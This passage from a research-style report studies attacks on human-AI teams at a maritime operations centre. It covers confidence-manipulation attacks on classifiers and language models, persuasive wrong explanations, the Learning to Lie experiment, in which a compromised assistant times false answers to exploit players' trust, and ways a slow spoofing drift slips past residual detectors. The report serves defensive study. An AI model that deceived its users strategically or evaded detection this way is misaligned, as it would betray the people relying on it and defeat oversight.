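| Chance that the feed is worthless | Confidence that the ship is inside | Confidence after radar agrees |
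|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 97% |
| 10% | 83% | 95% |
| 20% | 76% | 93% |
| 30% | 69% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 83% |

One independent check brings the officer's confidence back above 75% in every row, so looking for more evidence is a good response to doubt if there is time.

If the feed really has a 30% chance of being worthless, 69% is the right estimate and the officer is right to wait. The attack does damage when the officer doubts the feed more than the facts justify. Suppose the attacker has made only 2 in every 100 such reports worthless. The right estimate is then 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.2, or about 89%. An officer with 30% doubt would still hold back in all 100 cases, including the roughly 89 in which the ship is inside the area and interception is justified.

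The calculation assumes that a bad feed is uninformative, which fits a broken receiver better than a feed controlled by an opponent. If the opponent wants the patrol boat to go to the wrong place, a report that the ship is inside is a reason to think it is outside. The 20% in the calculation should then be lower. If it were zero, the overall estimate would fall to 63%.

### Measuring an AI system's confidence

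An attacker can also change the confidence that the AI assistant reports. Noticing this requires a measure of the assistant's normal calibration. The usual one is expected calibration error. To calculate it, an evaluator sorts a system's answers into groups with similar confidence and finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

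expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group × |average confidence − share right|)

Suppose the assistant makes 100 estimates. It reports 95% confidence for 50 of them and gets 45 (90%) right. It reports 60% confidence for the other 50 and gets 25 (50%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the expected calibration error, which would be zero for a perfectly calibrated system, is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075.

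However, a system that scores zero is not necessarily useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system can score zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The assistant above is right 70 times out of 100. If it reported 70% confidence every time, its calibration error would be zero, but the officer could no longer tell which estimates most needed checking.

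The error also depends on how the evaluator chooses the groups. Partly for this reason, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The assistant that reports 95% or 60% scores 0.176, while the one that always reports 70% scores 0.210, so the more useful assistant gets the better score.

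### Attacks that leave the answer alone

The first attacks that targeted only confidence were on image classifiers. A classifier usually has high confidence in its label for an image far from the border between two labels, and low confidence for an image close to it. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, changed images slightly to move correctly labelled ones towards the border and wrongly labelled ones away from it. They stopped before any image crossed the border, so every label stayed the same.

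In one example, a classifier labelled two pictures "tank". It was confident about the one that showed a tank and unsure about the one that showed binoculars. After the attack, it was more confident that the binoculars were a tank. The changes to the images could be smaller than in an ordinary attack, which has to change the label.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested an image classifier that was right about 78% of the time. With full access to the model, they changed each brightness value in an image by at most 0.5% of the full range. Accuracy stayed the same, but the classifier was now wrong on almost all of the 20% of predictions in which it was most confident. They also attacked it without access to its internals, making larger changes and using ten other models as stand-ins. For a user who keeps only predictions above some confidence level, this second attack raised the error rate from about 7%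 to about 30%, averaged over all possible levels.

An attack that makes the assistant more confident in wrong labels and less confident in correct ones could do a lot of damage at the operations centre if the assistant accepts confident labels automatically and sends doubtful ones to the officer. The officer would spend the shift checking correct labels while the assistant accepted wrong ones. An accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because accuracy has not changed.

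The attacker needs to know which labels are wrong, or have another model that can predict this fairly well. But Galil and El-Yaniv note that some attackers may not care whether the labels are correct. A smuggler might just want the classifier to report high confidence whenever it outputs the label "fishing boat".

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) tested attacks that raise or lower a model's confidence. The table shows the results for one classifier of German traffic signs, whose accuracy was 97.2% before and after every attack.

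| Attack | Average confidence | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 0.019 |
| Lower all confidence | 59.1% | 0.396 |
| Raise all confidence | 99.8% | 0.029 |
| Lower it for right answers, raise it for wrong ones | 59.7% | 0.419 |

The combined attack in the last row raised the calibration error from 0.05 to 0.61 on a set of everyday images. Raising confidence did little harm to the traffic-sign classifier because it was almost always right. The same attack would do more harm to a less accurate system.

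Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For signs the classifier was roughly 90% sure about, the attack needed an average of 12 queries to lower confidence by ten points and 99 to raise it by ten. If a similar attack cut the assistant's confidence in a correct label from 98% to 59%, the officer's confidence could fall below the 75% needed to act.

These attacks were harder to detect than ordinary ones. On the everyday images, one detector identified ordinary attacks with 98% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 65.5% when the attack lowered confidence and to 50.5%, about the same as guessing, when the attack raised it. The best of the three detectors still reached about 80% and 75%, respectively. Obadinma and colleagues also tried a wide range of defences, including two of their own, but significant weaknesses remained.

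Defences designed to stop an attacker from changing a system's labels protect its accuracy but leave its calibration insufficiently protected, according to *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024). An attacker could worsen the calibration figures that operators monitor until they take the system out of service, even though its answers are as accurate as before.

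All these results come from old image classifiers. They show that an attack can make a classifier's confidence an unreliable guide to its accuracy, but not how easily an attacker could do this to a current military system through a camera at sea.

### Confidence that language models state in words

A language model assistant can write "80% confident" beside its answer. The model generates this figure as text, like the rest of its response, and the figure may not reflect what the model's internal activity reveals about the answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside the models it studied, but the pattern encoding this information was almost unrelated to the pattern encoding stated confidence. Their cosine similarity was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. Adjusting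 the models' internal activity made stated confidence match the internal estimate more closely.

Even without an attack, the quality of models' stated confidence varies greatly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including spatial puzzles, precise calculations and facts the models could not know. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better). One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of the newer models.

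In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. One of them, the small open model Gemma-3-4B, was right only 15.7% of the time. These gaps may not be typical of the strongest models, but a team that runs a small model on a ship or a field laptop may see similar ones. The team would also have trouble noticing an attack that caused overconfidence, because the model would already be overconfident.

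The material around a question can also change a model's stated confidence. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), researchers gave a model the same partial reasoning in different contexts and asked how confident it was. On average, it stated more confidence when there was additional context than in the baseline setting. No attacker was involved, but the result suggests that someone who can add documents to what an assistant reads might raise its confidence without improving its reasoning.

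False material can change both an answer and the confidence in it. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) tested questions that models had mostly answered correctly on their own. When the researchers added misleading context, the models got most of them wrong, often with high certainty. For the watch officer, a false patrol report could therefore be both an input attack and a confidence attack, moving the ship on the assistant's map and raising the assistant's confidence in the new position.

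In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tried to lower models' stated confidence by making small changes to questions, such as typing errors and synonyms, and keeping those that reduced it. The largest reduction in average confidence was about 30%, but most were much smaller. One method substituted, swapped or removed words at random. Averaged across the main tests, it lowered confidence by 7.6 points and succeeded on 42.5% of questions.

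The same method also changed an average of 42% of the answers that had been right. That made it cruder than the attacks on image classifiers, which changed no labels. A changed answer may reveal the attack if the officer asks the same question twice in different words.

Obadinma and Zhu also added a string of words to the model's standing instructions. An attacker who did this once could lower confidence in the answers to every later question, including questions from users who had done nothing unusual. Most of the defences they tried failed or made matters worse. The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with further checks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. These models are old, so the results may not carry over to current ones.

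### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

An attacker may be able to make the officer sure of a wrong answer by changing the assistant's explanation, without changing its stated confidence. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested how much people trust wrong answers that come with plausible explanations. They imagined an attacker who controls an AI system's explanations, for example by intercepting and rewriting its text before the user sees it.

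The study had 205 participants, recruited from a US university and an online work platform. Each participant saw 40 exam-style questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics, each with an AI system's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right and came with valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong and came with explanations that a language model had written to sound plausible. The researchers varied the explanations' reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, and removed the least convincing ones.

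For each question, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating. The table leaves out the few who gave some other reason.

| Main reason for the rating | Share of wrong answers | Share of right answers | Mean trust in wrong answers | Mean trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Their own knowledge | 19.9% | 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
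| Their attitude to AI | 14.4% | 10.6% | 4.03 | 3.98 |

When participants relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, and the difference of 0.06 points was not statistically significant. When they relied on their own knowledge, they trusted right answers 1.29 points more than wrong ones. This larger difference came from higher trust in right answers, since trust in wrong answers was about the same in both cases.

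Across all the ratings, participants trusted wrong answers less, by about 0.37 points. The claim in the paper's abstract that users reported nearly identical trust in both kinds of explanation holds only for the ratings that participants based on the explanation.

The difference in trust between right and wrong answers depended heavily on the question's difficulty and subject. On easy questions, mean trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones (4.73 against 4.53). They also trusted wrong answers more in medicine and biology (5.10 against 4.76) and in business (5.07 against 4.56). In mathematics, law and history, they trusted wrong answers about a point less.

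The most successful explanations resembled expert writing and tended to cite sources or statistics in a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional language generally did worse. A calm paragraph of figures and references should therefore not make the watch officer more confident in an assistant's answer unless someone can check the figures.

False confidence can also turn into doubt once people start to notice errors. Fan and colleagues counted a wrong answer as detected if the participant rated it 3 or lower. After one detected error, average trust in the next answer was 4.1, but after ten in a row it was close to 2. Some of this difference probably arose because people who distrust everything are the most likely to produce long runs of low ratings. Over the whole session, trust fell by only 0.005 points per question.

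The comparison between 4.53 and 4.59 has a further weakness, because the table groups participants by the reason they gave for each rating. Those who recognised an answer as wrong would often have cited their own knowledge, leaving the explanation group with a higher proportion of people who couldn't tell whether the answer was right. These people would probably rate correct and incorrect answers similarly.

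The study also had no wrong answers without an explanation, so it can't show how much trust the explanations added. An attacker might have gained just as much trust by showing the wrong answer alone. The study does show that people who relied on explanations did not distinguish well between right and wrong answers.

The ratings measure self-reported trust, so someone who rates their trust in an answer 4.5 out of 7 might still check it before sending a patrol boat. Fan and colleagues suggest that their estimates are a lower bound for more complex settings, where people may be under time pressure. But they note that trained professionals may respond differently, so the effect on a watch officer could be larger or smaller.

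General-knowledge questions also differ from the officer's task because some participants already knew the answers, while training can't tell an officer where a particular ship is on a given night. The officer can look at the radar or call a patrol crew, but participants had little chance to check their answers. The survey warned them whenever they left the page, and the researchers excluded nine people who left more than five times.

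## How human and AI biases combine under attack

The watch officer is there partly to catch the assistant's mistakes, and the assistant can catch some of the officer's. They can do this only when they make different mistakes. The officer may recognise a local ferry that the assistant has labelled a tanker, and the assistant may notice a slow drift in a track that a tired officer has stopped watching.

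A bias is an error that consistently goes in one direction, so an opponent who learns the direction can exploit it. In 2022 the National Academies committee warned that the biases of people and AI systems can influence each other, often without the people noticing. It added that nobody had yet shown that AI reduces human bias in complex real-world settings, though many people assume it will.

### Human biases and AI biases

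Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one sees. Suppose the assistant puts the ship two miles inside the closed area and the radar puts it one mile outside. Averaging the two would put the ship half a mile inside, but an anchored officer who saw the assistant's figure first might settle on a mile and a half inside.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to read unclear evidence as support. An officer who already thinks the ship is an intruder may call the patrol crew that reported it but not ask the port whether the ship has left its berth.

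Automation bias can affect where people look as well as what they believe. In experiments from 1999 and 2001 that the National Academies committee cites, people whose displays highlighted possible targets were more likely to choose a highlighted target, even if it was the wrong one, and to miss targets that weren't highlighted.

These habits save effort and let people decide quickly, which is probably why people have them. An officer who worked out every track from scratch would soon fall behind.

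AI systems have biases of their own, the first of which comes from skewed training data. An assistant trained mostly on ordinary cargo traffic will tend to report cargo ships even where there are none. People introduce some of this skew. The committee cites a study that found designers make at least ten subjective decisions that could affect the quality of a machine-learning system. In 2022, the committee knew of no accepted practice for evaluating those decisions.

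AI systems can also be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. A typical image classifier trained to recognize eight types of ship assigns them probabilities that add up to 100%. A ship of a ninth type therefore gets one of the eight labels, sometimes with high confidence. An attacker can look for such inputs.

Language models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. If the officer asks "This ship is inside the closed area, isn't it?", the assistant becomes more likely to say yes whether or not the ship is inside, so a yes is weaker evidence. Suppose that when the officer asks neutrally, the assistant answers "inside" for 90% of ships that are inside and 30% of ships that are outside. That answer triples the odds that the ship is inside. If a leading question raises these rates to 95% and 80%, the same answer multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. Starting from even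 odds, the officer should be 75% confident that the ship is inside after the neutral question and 54% confident after the leading one.

The table shows how each human bias is likely to combine with each AI bias. The entries follow from the definitions, not from measurements.

| | Skewed training data | Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anchoring** | Reinforce. The officer starts from a skewed estimate and corrects it too little. | Reinforce. A figure of 95% holds the officer closer to the assistant's answer than 60% would. | Reinforce. The officer's first guess comes back as the assistant's estimate. |
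| **Confirmation bias** | Either. They reinforce each other if the officer learned from the same kind of traffic as the assistant, and may offset if not. | Either. High confidence ends the search if the answer fits the officer's belief. If it does not fit, the officer looks for reasons to reject it. | Reinforce. The officer looks for support and the assistant supplies it. |
| **Automation bias** | Reinforce. The officer accepts the skewed answer. | Reinforce. The officer skips the check when it is most needed. | Mostly reinforce. The officer mistakes their own opinion for a second one. A neutral question gives the assistant nothing to agree with. |

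Most pairs of human and AI biases reinforce each other. The clearest exceptions involve confirmation bias, because a stubborn officer is less likely to accept a wrong answer from the assistant. This protection is poor, though, since the same officer will also reject the assistant when it is right.

Corrections that people learn in peacetime can fail under attack. Suppose the assistant reports 95% confidence when it is right about 80% of the time, and the officer has learned to subtract 15 points. The officer's adjusted figure is then well calibrated. As in the earlier example, the officer needs 75% confidence to send the patrol boat, so 80% is enough. Now an attacker lowers the assistant's reported confidence to 80% without changing its answers. The officer still subtracts 15 points, gets 65% and keeps the boat in harbour.

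### Why people are not independent checkers

Navies and other organisations often put a person in charge of an AI system, assuming that the person will catch its errors. The National Academies committee concluded that research had shown this assumption to be wrong. Two independent checkers work in parallel, each judging the evidence before they compare answers. People who receive advice from an AI system work in series, because they start from its answer and then check it.

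The officer therefore reads "inside the closed area, 80% confidence" before opening the radar track or the patrol reports. That answer influences which report the officer opens first and how they interpret a blurred echo. The officer may still reject the answer, but they are now more likely to be wrong when the assistant is wrong.

An officer who works in series can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the assistant bases its 80% confidence, or odds of 4 to 1, on the AIS feed alone. The officer then looks at the AIS display, sees the ship inside the boundary, and treats this as new evidence that multiplies the odds by 4. The odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%, without any new evidence. If the AIS position is false, the check has made the officer more confident in it.

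The experiments behind the committee's conclusion date mostly from 1990 to 2005. In a 1995 study, image analysts working with an automatic target-recognition system rarely did better than either the analysts or the system alone. In a 2005 study, air traffic controllers did better alone than with an imperfect system for detecting conflicts between aircraft. Across three studies from 1994 to 2001, people who received wrong advice were "much more likely (30–60%)" to make errors than people who received none.

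That last range is ambiguous. If it means percentage points, wrong advice would raise a 20% error rate to between 50% and 80%. If it means a relative increase, the error rate would rise only to between 26% and 32%.

The way a system presents its advice can also affect how quickly people decide. A 1994 experiment compared ways of showing an AI system's confidence, such as percentages, bars and rankings. The advice did not significantly improve performance, even for novices, and most formats made people slower. Simple categories such as high, medium and low made them slightly faster than no advice. A 1990 study found that people slowed down significantly when a system gave several options similar confidence. An attacker could therefore try to delay people by making the assistant's confidence similar across the options, without making it choose a wrong one.

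In a 2021 helicopter study, pilots tended to follow the one route a planning system proposed, even when other routes would have saved time and fuel. Pilots who saw the constraints and several possible routes were more likely to choose the best one. This supports the committee's account of anchoring, because the pilots' decisions depended on whether the system gave them a single answer to start from.

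The machines in these studies are outdated. Today's systems are right far more often, so people get wrong advice less often, though they may also be less prepared for it. People have probably changed less. In the 2026 experiment by Fan and colleagues described earlier, people who relied on an AI system's explanations trusted its wrong answers almost as much as its right ones. The older experiments show that people's errors depend on the advice they get, but not that people never notice wrong advice.

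### What the loss of independence costs

Suppose the assistant judges whether ships are inside the closed area and is wrong 10% of the time, while the officer, working alone, is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of the time. If the officer instead sees the assistant's answer first, and wrong advice raises the officer's error rate to 50%, both are wrong 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% of the time. An attack that makes the assistant wrong 60% of the time raises these figures to 12% and 30%.

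| | Normal: assistant wrong 10% of the time | Under attack: assistant wrong 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Officer judges independently | Both wrong 2% of the time | Both wrong 12% of the time |
| Officer sees the advice first | Both wrong 5% of the time | Both wrong 30% of the time |

The question has only two answers, inside and outside, so whenever the human and the AI are both wrong, they agree. When the human sees the AI's advice before judging, shared errors rise by three per 100 ships in normal times, which a busy centre might never notice, and by 18 per 100 under attack.

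If the committee's range means percentage points, the 50% in this example is the lowest figure that fits it. The highest is 80%, which would make the human and the AI both wrong 48% of the time under attack. If the range means a relative increase, both would be wrong about 16% to 19% of the time under attack, not much worse than the 12% for independent judgments.

Counting only shared errors leaves out the errors that advice prevents. Suppose that right advice lowers the officer's error rate from 20% to 5%. In normal times the officer is then wrong 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the time, less than half as often as without the assistant. Under attack the officer is wrong 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 32% of the time, and would do better to switch the assistant off. The officer does equally well with or without the assistant when it is wrong a third of the time. An officer who doesn't know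 whether an attack is under way can't tell whether using the assistant lowers or raises their error rate.

Even the 12% may be too low, because an attacker can choose which ships to falsify. Suppose a quarter of ships are hard to judge, and the officer, working alone, gets half of those wrong but only 10% of the easy ones. The officer's overall error rate is still 20%. If the attacker falsifies the assistant's answers for all the hard ships and enough easy ones to reach 60% of the total, the officer and the assistant are both wrong on about 16% of ships, even if the officer never sees the assistant's answers.

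An officer who makes a judgment before seeing the assistant's advice avoids anchoring on it, but shared evidence, such as a spoofed AIS feed, can still mislead them both. These two kinds of dependence need different remedies, which a later section compares.

### A compromised assistant in a team of three

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the AI assistant works for the attacker. Twenty-five teams of three university students each played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an assistant, not knowing that it would turn against them.

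In each round, the players chose a difficulty level and answered a question individually. They then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and each divided points among the three players and the assistant. The team scored only the points given to whoever was right, so any points given to the assistant were lost if it was wrong. After each round, the players learned the correct answer and their score.

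For the first 10 rounds, the assistant was honest and was right 75% of the time. For the other 15, it predicted how the players' trust would change and used this to decide when a false answer would do the most damage. Its false answers repeated a mistake that the team's most accurate player had just made, so two good sources appeared to agree.

The researchers built two versions of this attacker, which predicted trust in different ways. One, used against 12 teams, relied on a formula from earlier research on trust in robots. The formula treats trust as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion:

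trust ~ Beta(1 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ, 1 + *w*ᶠ*n*ᶠ)

Here *n*ₛ and *n*ᶠ are the numbers of right and wrong answers a player has seen, and *w*ₛ and *w*ᶠ are how heavily each kind counts. The average of the distribution gives the expected trust:

expected trust = (1 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ) ÷ (2 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ + *w*ᶠ*n*ᶠ)

Expected trust starts at 50%, rises with right answers and falls with wrong ones. Musaffar and colleagues allowed different weights for trust in people and trust in the assistant, then scaled each player's trust in all four so that the values added up to 1. The table illustrates the basic formula, before this scaling, for a hypothetical assistant that makes five errors in a row.

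| Record before the five errors | Expected trust before | Expected trust after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 right, 2 wrong, all counting equally | 75% | 53% |
| 80 right, 20 wrong, all counting equally | 79% | 76% |
| 8 right, 2 wrong, with errors counting triple | 56% | 29% |

If trust worked like this, people would keep trusting a compromised assistant that had a long honest record, because the 100 earlier answers in the second row far outweigh the five errors. This is a good reason to worry about an assistant that has served the operations centre well for a year.

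However, the Beta formula did not describe the players very well. Musaffar and colleagues also trained a small neural network on how players actually divided their points. Using the current round and average performance over the last five rounds, the network predicted both the points and the team scores more accurately than the formula. For individual players' points, the formula did worse than assuming that everyone got an equal share. The later version of *Learning to Lie*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes the formula more favorably, saying it does not lag too far behind the network.

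Teams scored lower on average under both attackers than predicted from their first 10 rounds. The drop was significant for the 13 teams that faced the neural network attacker (p < 0.01), but not for the 12 that faced the Beta formula attacker (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attackers was also significant (p < 0.05). The paper's abstract says that both can effectively harm a team, which overstates the evidence for the Beta attacker. The main text shows the size of the drops only in charts.

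All 25 teams came under attack, so no group played 25 rounds with an honest assistant. Tiredness or a choice of harder questions could explain part of the fall, though neither would easily explain why one attacker did more damage than the other. No team played with an assistant that was wrong more often at random, so the experiment can't separate the harm done by well-timed false answers from the harm done by having a worse assistant.

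The players did become more suspicious of the assistant. Under the attacker with the neural network, the points they gave to its answers fell steadily (p < 0.001 for the trend). Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this distrust came only after the damage was done. The teams did not learn to rely more on their best player or less on their worst. One possible reason is that the assistant often agreed with the best player's wrong answers, which lowered the team's trust in both. But the players may also have been too similar in skill to tell apart.

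These players committed to their own answers before they saw the assistant's, which is the most important detail for the watch officer. They were not working in series in the usual sense, but the attack with the neural network still hurt them because they decided afterwards how much each answer should count. Making a first judgment alone protects a team only if the team then gives that judgment enough weight.

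The players also learned after every round who had been right. An officer may not find out for days, or ever, so distrust would grow more slowly at the operations centre. The attack would also be harder to carry out, because the attacker relied on the same feedback to predict trust. Partly for this reason, the researchers think the attack would be largely ineffective in real settings.

### Language models in the same game

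A team might avoid these human weaknesses by letting a second AI system decide whom to believe. Musaffar and colleagues tried this with four models that were current in early 2025. They told each model who had been right in earlier rounds, what the players had written to each other, and which answers everyone had chosen. The model then divided the points. The researchers withheld the trivia questions because the answers were probably in the models' training data.

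Over the 25 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than the human teams, and GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly lower. The attack significantly lowered all four models' scores. Scores fell most for the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers suggest that a small early error may grow as the reasoning continues. They also point out that these two models did best before the attack, so their scores had further to fall.

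GPT-4o mini scored noticeably higher when it could read the players' chat, but hardly any higher when it saw the full history of who had been right instead of the last three rounds. The chat seems to contain information about who knows what that a tally of right and wrong answers misses. It also gives an attacker another place to plant misinformation, although this attacker did not use it.

The models replayed games from the human experiment, so they faced false answers that the attacker had timed to mislead people. This makes their losses more striking, because an attacker that had studied the models might have done even better. The four models are far behind today's, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The result still shows that a second AI system is not automatically an independent checker if it judges from the same history and conversation.

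### How a false report about a cargo ship gained authority

The near-boarding of a Chinese cargo ship, described earlier, shows how a false statement can become more believable as people pass it on, even when no attacker is involved. CNN's original story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), dates the false report of nuclear components to the spring, during the war with Iran, and describes the immediate alarm it caused.

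The claim started from ordinary intelligence that US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had supplied about the ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command put this intelligence into a chatbot. The chatbot also used public information and signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals).

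Accounts differ on whether the analyst or the chatbot chose the extra material. Ynet reports that the system drew on signals intelligence in government databases, whereas The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed in the mixture. An analyst who had picked the material would at least have seen it and could have compared it with the answer. If the chatbot fetched it, the analyst may never have looked at the evidence behind the claim.

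At this point the claim was one chatbot's answer on one analyst's screen. The analyst then used AI again to put it into the standard format of an intelligence report. Ynet notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable. The format added no evidence, but it wrongly implied that the claim had been through the work that such reports normally involve.

Commanders who received the report were one step further from the evidence. They saw a finished document based on a secret source and began to prepare an interception. Anyone who joined the operation later would also have seen boarding teams getting ready and aircraft in the air, and may have taken this as a sign that somebody senior had checked the report.

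Suppose, for example, that the chatbot's claim deserved 20% confidence, or odds of 1 to 4. If the analyst's acceptance, the official format and the commanders' response each led the next person to double the odds, they would reach 2 to 1, or 67%. Each step would feel like a new reason to believe the claim, even though all of them would rest on the same chatbot answer.

Several of the biases described above fit this case. The analyst seems to have accepted the chatbot's output without enough checking, and later readers trusted it because of its format. Confirmation bias may also have contributed. The United States had gone to war over a vow to keep nuclear weapons from Iran, as Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* points out, so a report of nuclear components was close to what commanders already feared. This is an inference, as CNN's sources do not appear to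 have described the commanders' thinking.

Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several sources told CNN younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and that some officials said the tools put analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster. Different parts of the government used different tools, and there was no single standard for verifying their output. The Indian Express reports that, according to one source, similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. If so, the analyst's mistake was partly a predictable result of how the work was organised.

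All of this rests on anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. In *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a Defense Department official told the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to rigorous verification. Three senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Their letter also cites reports that an AI targeting system used outdated geographical data for a strike in Minab, Iran.

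The officials who stopped the boarding shortly before it was due to begin discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They also discovered that AI had helped write the report, which the analyst had known from the start. A note at the top of the report saying that its main claim came from a chatbot could have given every later reader a reason to ask for the manifest.

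## How machines check for false inputs

Officials had time to recheck the evidence behind one alarming report about a Chinese cargo ship. The watch officer can't do that for several hundred tracks an hour, but a computer can check each one as it arrives. It can compare readings from different sensors, examine the signal or file itself, or verify who sent it. All of these checks miss some attacks, and most also raise false alarms.

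### Comparing a report with a prediction

A tracking system continually estimates the ship's position and uses that estimate to predict the next sensor report. The residual, *r*, is the difference between the actual report and the prediction. For a position on a map, *r* has an east-west part and a north-south part. Some difference is normal because sensors are noisy and ships turn. A covariance matrix, *S*, describes the normal spread. It contains the variance (the squared standard deviation) on each axis and a measure of how much the errors on the two axes vary together.

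The test turns the residual into a single score and raises an alarm when

*r*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*r* > threshold.

If the errors on the two axes are unrelated, the score is calculated by dividing the offset on each axis by the standard deviation of that axis's errors, squaring the results and adding them. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) shows how to set the threshold. If the noise follows a bell curve and nobody is attacking, the score exceeds a threshold of 9.21 in one report in a hundred on average, and a threshold of 4.60 in one in ten.

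Suppose the standard deviation is 50 metres on each axis and the threshold is 9.21. A report 120 metres east and 90 metres north of the prediction scores (120/50)² + (90/50)² = 9.0 and passes. A report 150 metres east and 90 metres north scores 12.24 and sets off the alarm. A threshold of 4.60 would catch both, but with ten times as many false alarms. Even at 9.21, where the false alarm rate is 1%, 300 ships each reporting once a minute would set off about 180 false alarms an hour.

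An alarm shows that the report and the prediction differ by more than usual, but it doesn't identify the cause. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*, a 2026 survey, describes tests in which three phones reliably scored above the threshold under strong spoofing. Their scores also rose when satellite signals were weak or bounced off nearby surfaces.

### Why a slow drift gets through

The prediction comes from earlier reports, so an attacker who moves the reported position gradually also moves the prediction. Suppose the system shifts its estimate halfway towards each new report, and the attacker adds 20 metres of error each time. The residual settles at 40 metres, because each update halves it to 20 metres and the attacker then adds another 20. The score from the drift alone is (40/50)² = 0.64, far below 9.21. After 60 reports, the ship appears 1.2 kilometres from its true position.

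With ordinary noise added, the alarm would sound on roughly 3% of reports instead of 1%. A system that also estimates the ship's speed would treat the steady drift as real movement, so the residual would shrink towards zero.

One remedy is to keep a running total of the scores:

new total = max(0, old total + score − *b*)

The allowance *b* must be slightly higher than the average score in normal conditions, which is 2 for a two-part residual. Suppose *b* is 3 and the alarm sounds when the total passes 12. An attacker who keeps every report 120 metres east and 90 metres north of the prediction never triggers the single-report test, but adds 6 to the total each time and triggers the alarm on the third report. The 20-metre drift still goes undetected because it raises the average score only from 2 to 2.64.

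Murguia and Ruths also worked out the worst case, an attacker who knows the whole system and keeps each score just low enough to avoid an alarm. The limit on the long-run error such an attacker can cause is √(threshold ÷ *b*) times as high under the single-report test as under the running total. With *b* close to 2, that is 1.5 times at the 10% false-alarm setting and 2.1 times at the 1% setting. The paper's summary, "at least two times", is true only at the 1% setting. These limits apply only to systems that return to a steady state on their own, like the chemical reactor in the paper's simulation. A ship's position does not correct itself this way, so a running total slows the attacker but does not cap the final error.

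A more useful check compares the satellite position with a measurement the attacker can't alter. In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) built a detector that does this for cars. It compares how far the car has moved according to satellite positions with how far it has moved according to its own motion sensors, and builds up evidence over time. They trained it on one set of drives and tested it on others.

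| Test | Spoofed samples caught | False alarms on normal samples | Attacks caught | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen drives from the training set | 84.8% | 0.27% | All | 3.5 seconds |
| A second set of drives | 95.4% | 1.3% | 75% | 19 seconds |
| One continuous sequence | 83.0% | 12.7% | Both | 35 seconds |

Without the accumulated evidence, the detector caught only 12% of spoofed samples in the first test. The method compares least favorably in the last row, which is the closest to real use. An existing detector caught both attacks in that sequence sooner on average, with no false alarms. The method also assumes that the attacker hasn't tampered with the motion sensors. A watch officer can use coastal radar the way the method uses the car's motion sensors, as long as nobody has interfered with the radar.

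### Residuals in real shipping

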